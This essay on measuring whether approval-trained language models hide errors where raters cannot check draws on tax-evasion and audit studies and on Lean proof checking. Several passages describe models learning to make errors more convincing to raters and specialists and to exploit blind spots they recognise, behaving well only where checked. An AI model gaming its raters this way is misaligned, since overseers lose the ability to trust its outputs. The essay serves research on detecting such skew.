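US employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they pay each worker, and they withhold tax from the wages. Banks report the interest they pay but usually withhold nothing. A plumber's private customers typically neither report their payments nor withhold tax. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates how much income of each kind taxpayers misreport.

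| Kind of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Others report most of it but withhold no tax | 6% |
| Others report little or none of it, as with one-person businesses | 55% |

The share is the amount taxpayers understate minus the amount they overstate, divided by what they should have reported. It counts dollars, so it differs from the error rates used to measure a model's skew. The figures come mainly from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted upwards for evasion the auditors probably missed. The IRS still relied largely on those audits for its projections for 2022. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed the update due in 2025.

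Differences other than checking may also contribute to the gap of 54 percentage points between these kinds of income. A worker copies one number from a form, whereas a plumber has to keep track of every job and expense and so is more likely to make honest mistakes, which is the difficulty confound again. Withholding also removes much of the temptation to misreport, because the tax has already left the worker's pay. And people who want to evade tax may prefer self-employment. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that the IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate misreporting from mistakes.

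The direction of the errors gives some indication of whether they are arithmetic slips, which should be about equally common in both directions. GAO analysed audits of people who ran a business alone. About 28% had reported that income correctly, 65% had reported too little, by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of about $3,500. If slips also led 7.5% to report too little, about 57% underreported for some other reason. In dollars, total understatements were about 33 times total overstatements.

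Some of those 57% made honest mistakes. Forgetting a cash payment lowers reported income and forgetting an expense raises it, but taxpayers have a good reason to remember expenses they can deduct. Auditors may also search harder for missing income than for missing deductions. Even so, honest mistakes would have to be very lopsided to produce this pattern.

### Letters to firms in Ecuador

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax agency began to use information it had collected but rarely checked. It sent almost 8,000 notices to companies whose declared revenue was lower than the total reported by customers, banks and other sources. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the companies responded. The notices concerned past years, so the companies could change their reports but not the business they had already done.

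Between 11% and 19% of the companies that received notices filed an amended return, depending on the round. In the first round, the agency told companies only that a discrepancy existed, and those that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. In later rounds, the agency gave its own figure, and those that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents. More than a third of the companies that amended in the later rounds matched the agency's figure exactly.

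The companies also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they reported. In a sample notice, the company had declared $190,500 in revenue and the tax agency's figure was $255,300, a difference of $64,800. Companies in Ecuador had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest. If the company had raised only its revenue, it would have owed another $13,770 in tax. With 96 cents of new costs for each extra dollar, its profit would have risen by only $2,592 and its tax by about $551.

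Carrillo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of tax evasion, in which a company chooses its report to maximise

(1 − p) · u(true profit − tax on reported profit) + p · u(true profit − tax on true profit − penalty)

Here p is the chance that the agency catches and punishes the evasion, and u is the value the owner places on the money left over. In this version, p rises when reported profit looks small compared with reported revenue, and jumps to its maximum when a company reports less revenue than the agency can prove. A company that responds should therefore raise its reported revenue to exactly the proven amount. It can then report more costs, because the agency has only partial records of those and needs an expensive audit to check the rest.

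An honest explanation is also possible, since a company that forgot some sales may have forgotten the costs of making them. Across all active companies in the data, average reported costs were about 94% of average reported revenue, so real costs of around 94 cents per dollar of forgotten sales would be unremarkable.

Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this was the main cause:

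- 28% of the notified companies had originally reported no revenue at all, which is hard to do by accident.
- A company with high profit margins should also have high margins on the sales it forgot, but the correlation between the two was −0.01.
- Companies tended to add costs that are hard to verify, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the increase in reported costs was probably fake. Some of it could have been real, because their model implies that some companies had understated both revenue and costs in order to look small, and these companies could now add real costs. The study had no randomly chosen control group, since the agency had picked companies partly by the size of the discrepancy. But companies that received no notice almost never amended their returns, so the notices very likely caused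 the changes. Carrillo and colleagues mention a similar result from Philippine customs, where enforcement against one way of avoiding duties led importers to use another.

### Auditing every road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, assigned audits at random among more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction started that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The others faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

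To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained. Olken's team also collected local prices and asked villagers about wages, then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village had reported spending. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team built short test roads to measure these ordinary losses and avoid counting them as theft.

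The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. Even when an audit was certain, theft could go undetected, because auditors mostly found faults in procedure and paperwork, which do not prove theft.

Some misconduct seems to have shifted from theft to nepotism. In the audited villages, relatives of local officials became more likely to get jobs on the project. Hiring a relative who does the work leaves no gap between reported and actual spending, so officials could do favours this way without stealing. Officials who expected an audit may also have wanted workers who would keep quiet, in which case the hiring helped hide theft instead of replacing it. Theft and nepotism can't be measured in the same unit, so we can't calculate how much of the eight-point gain the extra nepotism offset.

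The results in Ecuador and Indonesia probably differed because one form of misconduct could replace another more easily in Ecuador. The notices there improved checks on revenue only, and on a tax return, a false dollar of costs fully offsets a newly declared dollar of revenue. In Indonesia, the audit covered the whole project, and a job for a relative is a poor substitute for cash. Similarly, a language model's errors can move only where the model has another answer to give.

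### How a trained model differs from a manager

What managers, taxpayers and trained models gain depends on what somebody checks. The evidence about people shows that a better check on one kind of figure can change other kinds, but it is a poor guide to how large that effect would be in a model.

People can respond to a check as soon as they hear about it. Companies in Ecuador read one notice and adjusted past returns to match it. Training shifts a model's errors only gradually, through many rewarded answers. So a model may not adapt to a new rule as quickly as people do, unless it can read about the rule and use what it reads.

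Even a small chance of an audit can deter somebody who fears prison or ruin, but a model in training loses only the reward for the answer in which raters catch an error. If 1/β is 4 in the formula for ideal training, raters who catch 4% of some kind of error reduce the odds of that error by only about 15%.

Researchers also know whether a person who misreports is likely to overstate or understate a figure. A taxpayer gains by reporting less profit, and a manager just short of a bonus target gains by reporting more. Overstating a journey time improves a model's ratings only if raters happen to prefer higher numbers. For many errors raters have no such preference, so comparing overstatements with understatements would reveal little, although it was very informative for one-person businesses.

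Honest errors gather in hard-to-check places both in people's reports and in a model's outputs, but researchers who study managers or taxpayers can't observe the same people without the incentive to misreport. They have to rely on substitutes, such as the taxpayers who overstate their income or the material lost from a test road. Researchers who study a trained model can compare it with the baseline model and can also train a ground-truth arm.

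## When most of the output is beyond checking

A baseline model and a ground-truth arm are useful only if researchers have easy-to-check parts to compare with the hard ones and can find the errors in both. Both conditions are difficult to meet in research-level work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made plausible scientific papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to check. When almost nothing in an output is easy to check, the comparison group becomes too small to be useful. When specialists also miss errors in the hardest parts, the gold labels are wrong, and collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

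### Too few easy parts to compare

In the worked test of skew, half of the 2,000 parts from each checkpoint were easy to check. Training cut the error rate from 20% to 10% in easy parts and from 40% to 38% in hard ones, which raised the log odds ratio by 0.73. With those error rates, the standard error of the change is

√(17.4 / number of easy parts + 8.4 / number of hard parts)

The table keeps the error rates and the total of 2,000 parts the same and changes only the share that is easy to check.

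| Easy share | Easy parts | Errors in them after training | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.41 to 1.04 | 99% |
| 20% | 400 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.29 to 1.16 | 91% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 1.32 | 67% |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 0.42 | −0.10 to 1.55 | 41% |
| 2% | 40 | 4 | 0.66 | −0.57 to 2.02 | 20% |

At 2%, the standard error is four times as large as at 50%, and nearly all of it comes from the 40 easy parts. Labelling more hard parts would barely reduce it.

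Researchers can fix this by generating more text. If 2% of the parts are easy to check, they need about 50,000 parts to get 1,000 easy ones, but they have to label only those 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the rest. A bigger problem is that the easy-to-check parts of a research paper may be mostly dates, names and simple arithmetic, and comparing those with a new lemma brings back the difficulty confound. Researchers can't match parts on difficulty if none of the difficult work is easy to check.

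The effect may also be smaller. Under ideal training with β at 1, the skew rises by the difference in verifiability, so the worked test's rise of 0.73 requires a gap of 73 percentage points. If raters catch only 25% of errors in the most checkable parts and 5% in the rest, the rise is 0.20, and detecting it takes roughly 13 times as many parts.

### When specialists miss errors too

Now suppose there are plenty of easy parts, but the specialists who supply the gold labels find 95% of the errors in easy parts and only 40% of those in hard parts, and never flag a correct part. In the last row, training also makes errors in hard parts more convincing to the specialists, so they find only 20% of them.

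| | Easy parts: true → found | Hard parts: true → found | True log odds ratio | Measured log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 20% → 19% | 40% → 16% | 0.98 | −0.21 |
| After approval training | 10% → 9.5% | 38% → 15.2% | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| The same, with 20% detection in hard parts | 10% → 9.5% | 38% → 7.6% | 1.71 | −0.24 |

The baseline model makes twice as many errors in hard parts, but the labels show fewer errors there than in easy parts. If the specialists also wrongly flagged 5% of the correct hard parts, they would report a 19% error rate in both groups, and the skew would seem to be zero.

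The change in skew is much less affected. The measured change in the second row is 0.74, close to the true 0.73, because the effect of missing the same fraction of errors before and after training nearly cancels out. This is a good reason to rely on the change rather than on the skew of a single model.

That protection fails in the last row, where the measured change is close to zero. A model that has learned to write more convincingly around its errors could fool specialists as well as raters, so the labels may become less accurate as the model gets better at this. A ground-truth arm doesn't correct the problem if specialists can still find its errors as easily as the baseline's. Leaving out the parts that specialists can't settle doesn't correct it either, since those parts may contain many of the hidden errors.

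### Estimating the errors nobody found

Tax researchers have long had to estimate errors that auditors miss. One method takes its name from Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). It models the chance that an examiner finds an error along with the chance that the error exists. In its simplest form,

share of returns with detected evasion = P(evasion) × P(detection, if there is evasion)

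A single detection figure can't separate how common evasion is from how often examiners catch it. If examiners detect evasion on 16% of returns, perhaps 40% of taxpayers evade and examiners catch 40% of them, or perhaps 20% evade and examiners catch 80%. Comparing examiners helps. If the tax agency assigns returns without regard to how much evasion they contain, an examiner who finds twice as much as a colleague is probably twice as good at finding it.

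For a language model, researchers could assign outputs to specialists at random. In the example above, the average specialist finds 40% of the errors in hard parts and so reports a 16% error rate. Suppose the best specialist finds 80% and reports 32%. Treating that specialist as perfect gives an estimate much closer to the true 40%, but still too low. If the best specialist also finds every error in easy parts, the baseline's estimated log odds ratio is 0.63, compared with the true 0.98 and the raw −0.21.

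*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied a fuller version to audits of US tax returns for 1982 and 1985. One equation predicts how much income a taxpayer hides from traits such as income, tax rate and occupation. The other predicts the fraction the examiner finds, with a separate average for each of the 43 examiners who handled the most cases in each year. The average examiner found about half of the hidden income, so the estimated total was roughly double what the audits found.

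The model assumes that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. Its basic version also assumes that the amount hidden is unrelated to how hard it is to find, after accounting for the recorded traits, though Feinstein relaxes this in an extension. The absolute detection rates are the least reliable results because they depend on how much the best examiners detect, and estimates of that varied from about 75% to over 90% between versions of the model.

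Tax experts expect false deductions to be easier to detect than hidden income because deductions leave a paper trail, but the model estimated a slightly lower detection rate for deductions. This is particularly worrying for a test of skew, and Feinstein takes it as a reason to be careful with absolute rates. Feinstein's estimate of total lost tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the IRS's estimate of $84.9 billion. The IRS based its estimates largely on a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked returns using records they didn't normally have. But two methods can produce similar totals and still differ on where the errors are.

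### Random audits that missed evasion by the richest

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, show how badly a random sample can mislead when the people checking it consistently miss certain kinds of errors. They studied 105,167 US taxpayers whom the IRS had audited at random for 2006 to 2013. They count honest mistakes as evasion because they don't try to separate the two.

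Auditors found that taxpayers across most of the income distribution had left out 4% to 5% of their true income. For the top 0.01%, they found that 0.6% was left out, which, taken at face value, would mean the richest Americans were the most honest.

The audits were poor at finding money in foreign accounts. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown that led many people to declare accounts they had hidden. Among those who first declared a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been randomly audited, and auditors had flagged a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five cases. This group excludes anyone whom an audit had already caught and made to comply, so it somewhat exaggerates the failure. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% later appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the audits had suggested.

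The auditors also rarely examined the accounts of private companies whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. In the random audits of individuals, they found that owners had left out 4.6% of this income. A separate programme audited 4,515 S corporations, one type of such company, and found that they had left out 19.5%.

Guyton and colleagues then estimated what the audits had missed, using three sets of assumptions.

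| | Share of the top 1%'s true income that went unreported | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 2.3% | 11.4% |
| Low-end correction | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| Main correction | 9.2% | 33.0% |
| High-end correction | 14.9% | 44.2% |

With the low-end correction, the top 1% hide about the same share of their income as everyone else, and with the other two they hide more. The rich had appeared more honest because auditors could see only part of what they hid. The size of the correction is uncertain, and other economists, Auten and Splinter, estimate the top 1%'s share of unreported income at only about 18%.

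Detection-controlled estimation doesn't solve this problem. The version the IRS uses assumes that some auditors find everything. Because it works by comparing auditors, it can recover only evasion that at least some of them were able to find. If no auditor has the foreign bank's records, it misses the hidden accounts too. The method also mainly estimates a total, and dividing that total among income groups requires further assumptions. Guyton and colleagues found that changing those assumptions moved the estimated rate for the top 0.1% by about ten percentage points.

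They also suggest that evasion and poor detection go together because the fixed cost of setting up a shell company is trivial for somebody with a very high income, and frequent audits make the expense more worthwhile.

### Planted errors, late answers and weaker raters

Planted errors can show how much specialists miss. Feinstein made a similar suggestion, which was to give outstanding examiners a set of reference cases and use their results to calibrate everyone else. With planted errors, researchers know the truth and don't need to assume that anyone is perfect. They can then correct the labels with

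true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If specialists flag 19% of hard parts, wrongly flag 5% of correct ones and catch 40% of planted errors, the corrected error rate is (19 − 5)/(40 − 5), or 40%. But if the 40% catch rate comes from only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 50%, which puts the error rate between 31% and 54%.

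The correction also assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as the model's own, which is doubtful because training may have removed the model's easy-to-find errors. If specialists catch 40% of planted errors but only 20% of the trained model's, the formula gives an error rate of 19% when the true rate is 38%. It is better to plant copies of mistakes the model is known to have made on similar material.

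The answers to some questions arrive later. The crackdown on foreign accounts, for example, revealed in 2009 what auditors had missed in 2007. Guyton and colleagues assumed in their main estimate that the top 0.01% owned 36% of the wealth in tax havens, and later bank reports, for 2015 to 2018, put the figure at about 33%.

A suitable question for a language model might be what result a week-long simulation will give, if the model can work that out by reasoning. Raters judge the answer on the day it is given, and the simulation later shows whether it was right. Forecasts are less suitable because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. The questions whose answers eventually become known may also be unrepresentative, just as the people who declared their accounts weren't a random sample of those who had hidden them.

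Researchers can also create a blind spot by limiting raters' tools, as in the randomised experiment, on material that experts can still judge. For example, they could let raters run the code for only half of the kinds of programming task, and use reliable tests to get good gold labels for both halves. This solves both measurement problems, but the material is easier, so the result is useful only if it also holds for work that nobody can judge.

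The opposite approach is to make difficult work easier to check. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of each paper's claims, evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer can examine one link at a time. A map might expose missing evidence, but somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

### 722 manuscripts and a proof checker

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes supply the gold label. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that recent AI systems now let mathematicians check their own papers this way. A proof that only a handful of experts could follow can therefore be fully checked. Ma points out that the rest of science has no equivalent.

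On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

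The three withdrawals are almost no evidence that errors gather where no program checks the proof, because they all resulted from one mistake. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake placed at random would fall among them about 55% of the time.

In a larger comparison, experts could referee a random sample of manuscripts from each group, or somebody could write Lean proofs for a random sample of the manuscripts that lack them. This would show how often the model's written proofs are wrong when no program has checked them, and whether the mistakes are in the steps that referees find hardest to follow. It would not by itself show that training caused a skew, because the two groups probably differ for other reasons.

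The most serious problem is that a false theorem can't have a valid Lean proof. Suppose 72 of the 722 manuscripts are wrong, and OpenAI tries to write Lean proofs for a random 400. About 40 of those are wrong, so their proofs must fail. If OpenAI succeeds on 325 of the other 360, the 397 manuscripts without Lean proofs include all 72 wrong ones. Their error rate is 18%, while the rate for the 325 with proofs is zero, even though the model was equally likely to make a mistake in any manuscript OpenAI tried to check. The gap comes entirely from sorting the manuscripts after the model wrote them.

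Subject matter probably contributes as well. Lean proofs build on a shared library of existing results, so a paper in a field the library covers poorly is harder to translate, and its proof may also be harder to get right. Timing could matter too, because according to Xena, OpenAI appears to have published before some of the Lean code was finished.

Even when a paper has Lean code, a program may not have checked its main result. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, Manuscript 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code to see what it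 establishes before relying on it.

Those 38 theorems might allow a better comparison than the two groups of manuscripts. Each paper contains a part that Lean has checked and a main result that it hasn't, so the author, field and date are the same for both. But the main result is usually harder, so researchers would still have to match on difficulty.

To test whether errors gather where raters can't check, researchers should use Lean to compare two copies of a model, one trained on approval and one on ground truth, on the same new theorems. A separate team would translate each proof into Lean step by step without knowing which copy wrote it. A step that Lean can show to be false is a definite error. A step that the team can't translate is unresolved, and counting it as an error would bring back the bias towards fields with good libraries. The translations also have to be faithful, because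 a team that quietly repairs a faulty step hides the error. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that hasty, poor translation of mathematics would probably cause lasting damage.

### From checkable work to uncheckable work

One reason to extend a result from checkable to uncheckable work is that the same weights produce both. Under training on approval, the pressure against an error weakens gradually as raters become less likely to catch it, and the formula for that pressure has no sudden jump when the detection rate reaches zero. If errors rise steadily as detection falls from 90% to 60% to 30%, it is reasonable to expect even more at 5%.

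The tax data give this argument some support, because extending a trend from groups with better labels was more accurate than measuring directly with bad labels. Auditors found that most income groups had left out 4% to 5% of their income. Applying that rate to the top 1% would have given a figure closer to all three corrected estimates than the 2.3% that auditors found there.

But even that guess was below the lowest corrected estimate, because the rich could hide income in ways that barely existed elsewhere. A language model's uncheckable work may also contain kinds of error that never appear in its checkable work. You can't learn from a study of school maths how often a model cites a theorem that isn't in the source, since school maths rarely needs citations. Egashira and colleagues also found that models learn to exploit blind spots they can recognise, so a model might behave well on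 short programs that somebody will obviously run and differently on a long research report.

Raters' preference for smooth writing is another reason for caution. Suppose raters reject 10% of right answers for reading awkwardly, and 1/β is 4. Where raters catch 90% of errors, training reduces an error rate of 40% to about 2.6%. Without the preference it would fall to 1.8%, a difference that few studies could detect. Where raters catch nothing, the same preference raises the error rate from 40% to 50%, an increase that researchers could hardly predict from the checkable work.

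A skew on checkable work that remains after comparison with a ground-truth arm is therefore a reason to expect more errors where nobody can check, but a poor guide to how many more. Finding no skew is weaker evidence that uncheckable work is sound, especially if the checkable work was all of one kind. Researchers can test how far the trend extends by fitting it on material where raters catch between 30% and 90% of errors, then predicting the error rate on material where raters catch about 10% and the gold label comes from a Lean proof or an answer that becomes known later. If that prediction fails, they have little reason to trust the trend for work with no gold label.
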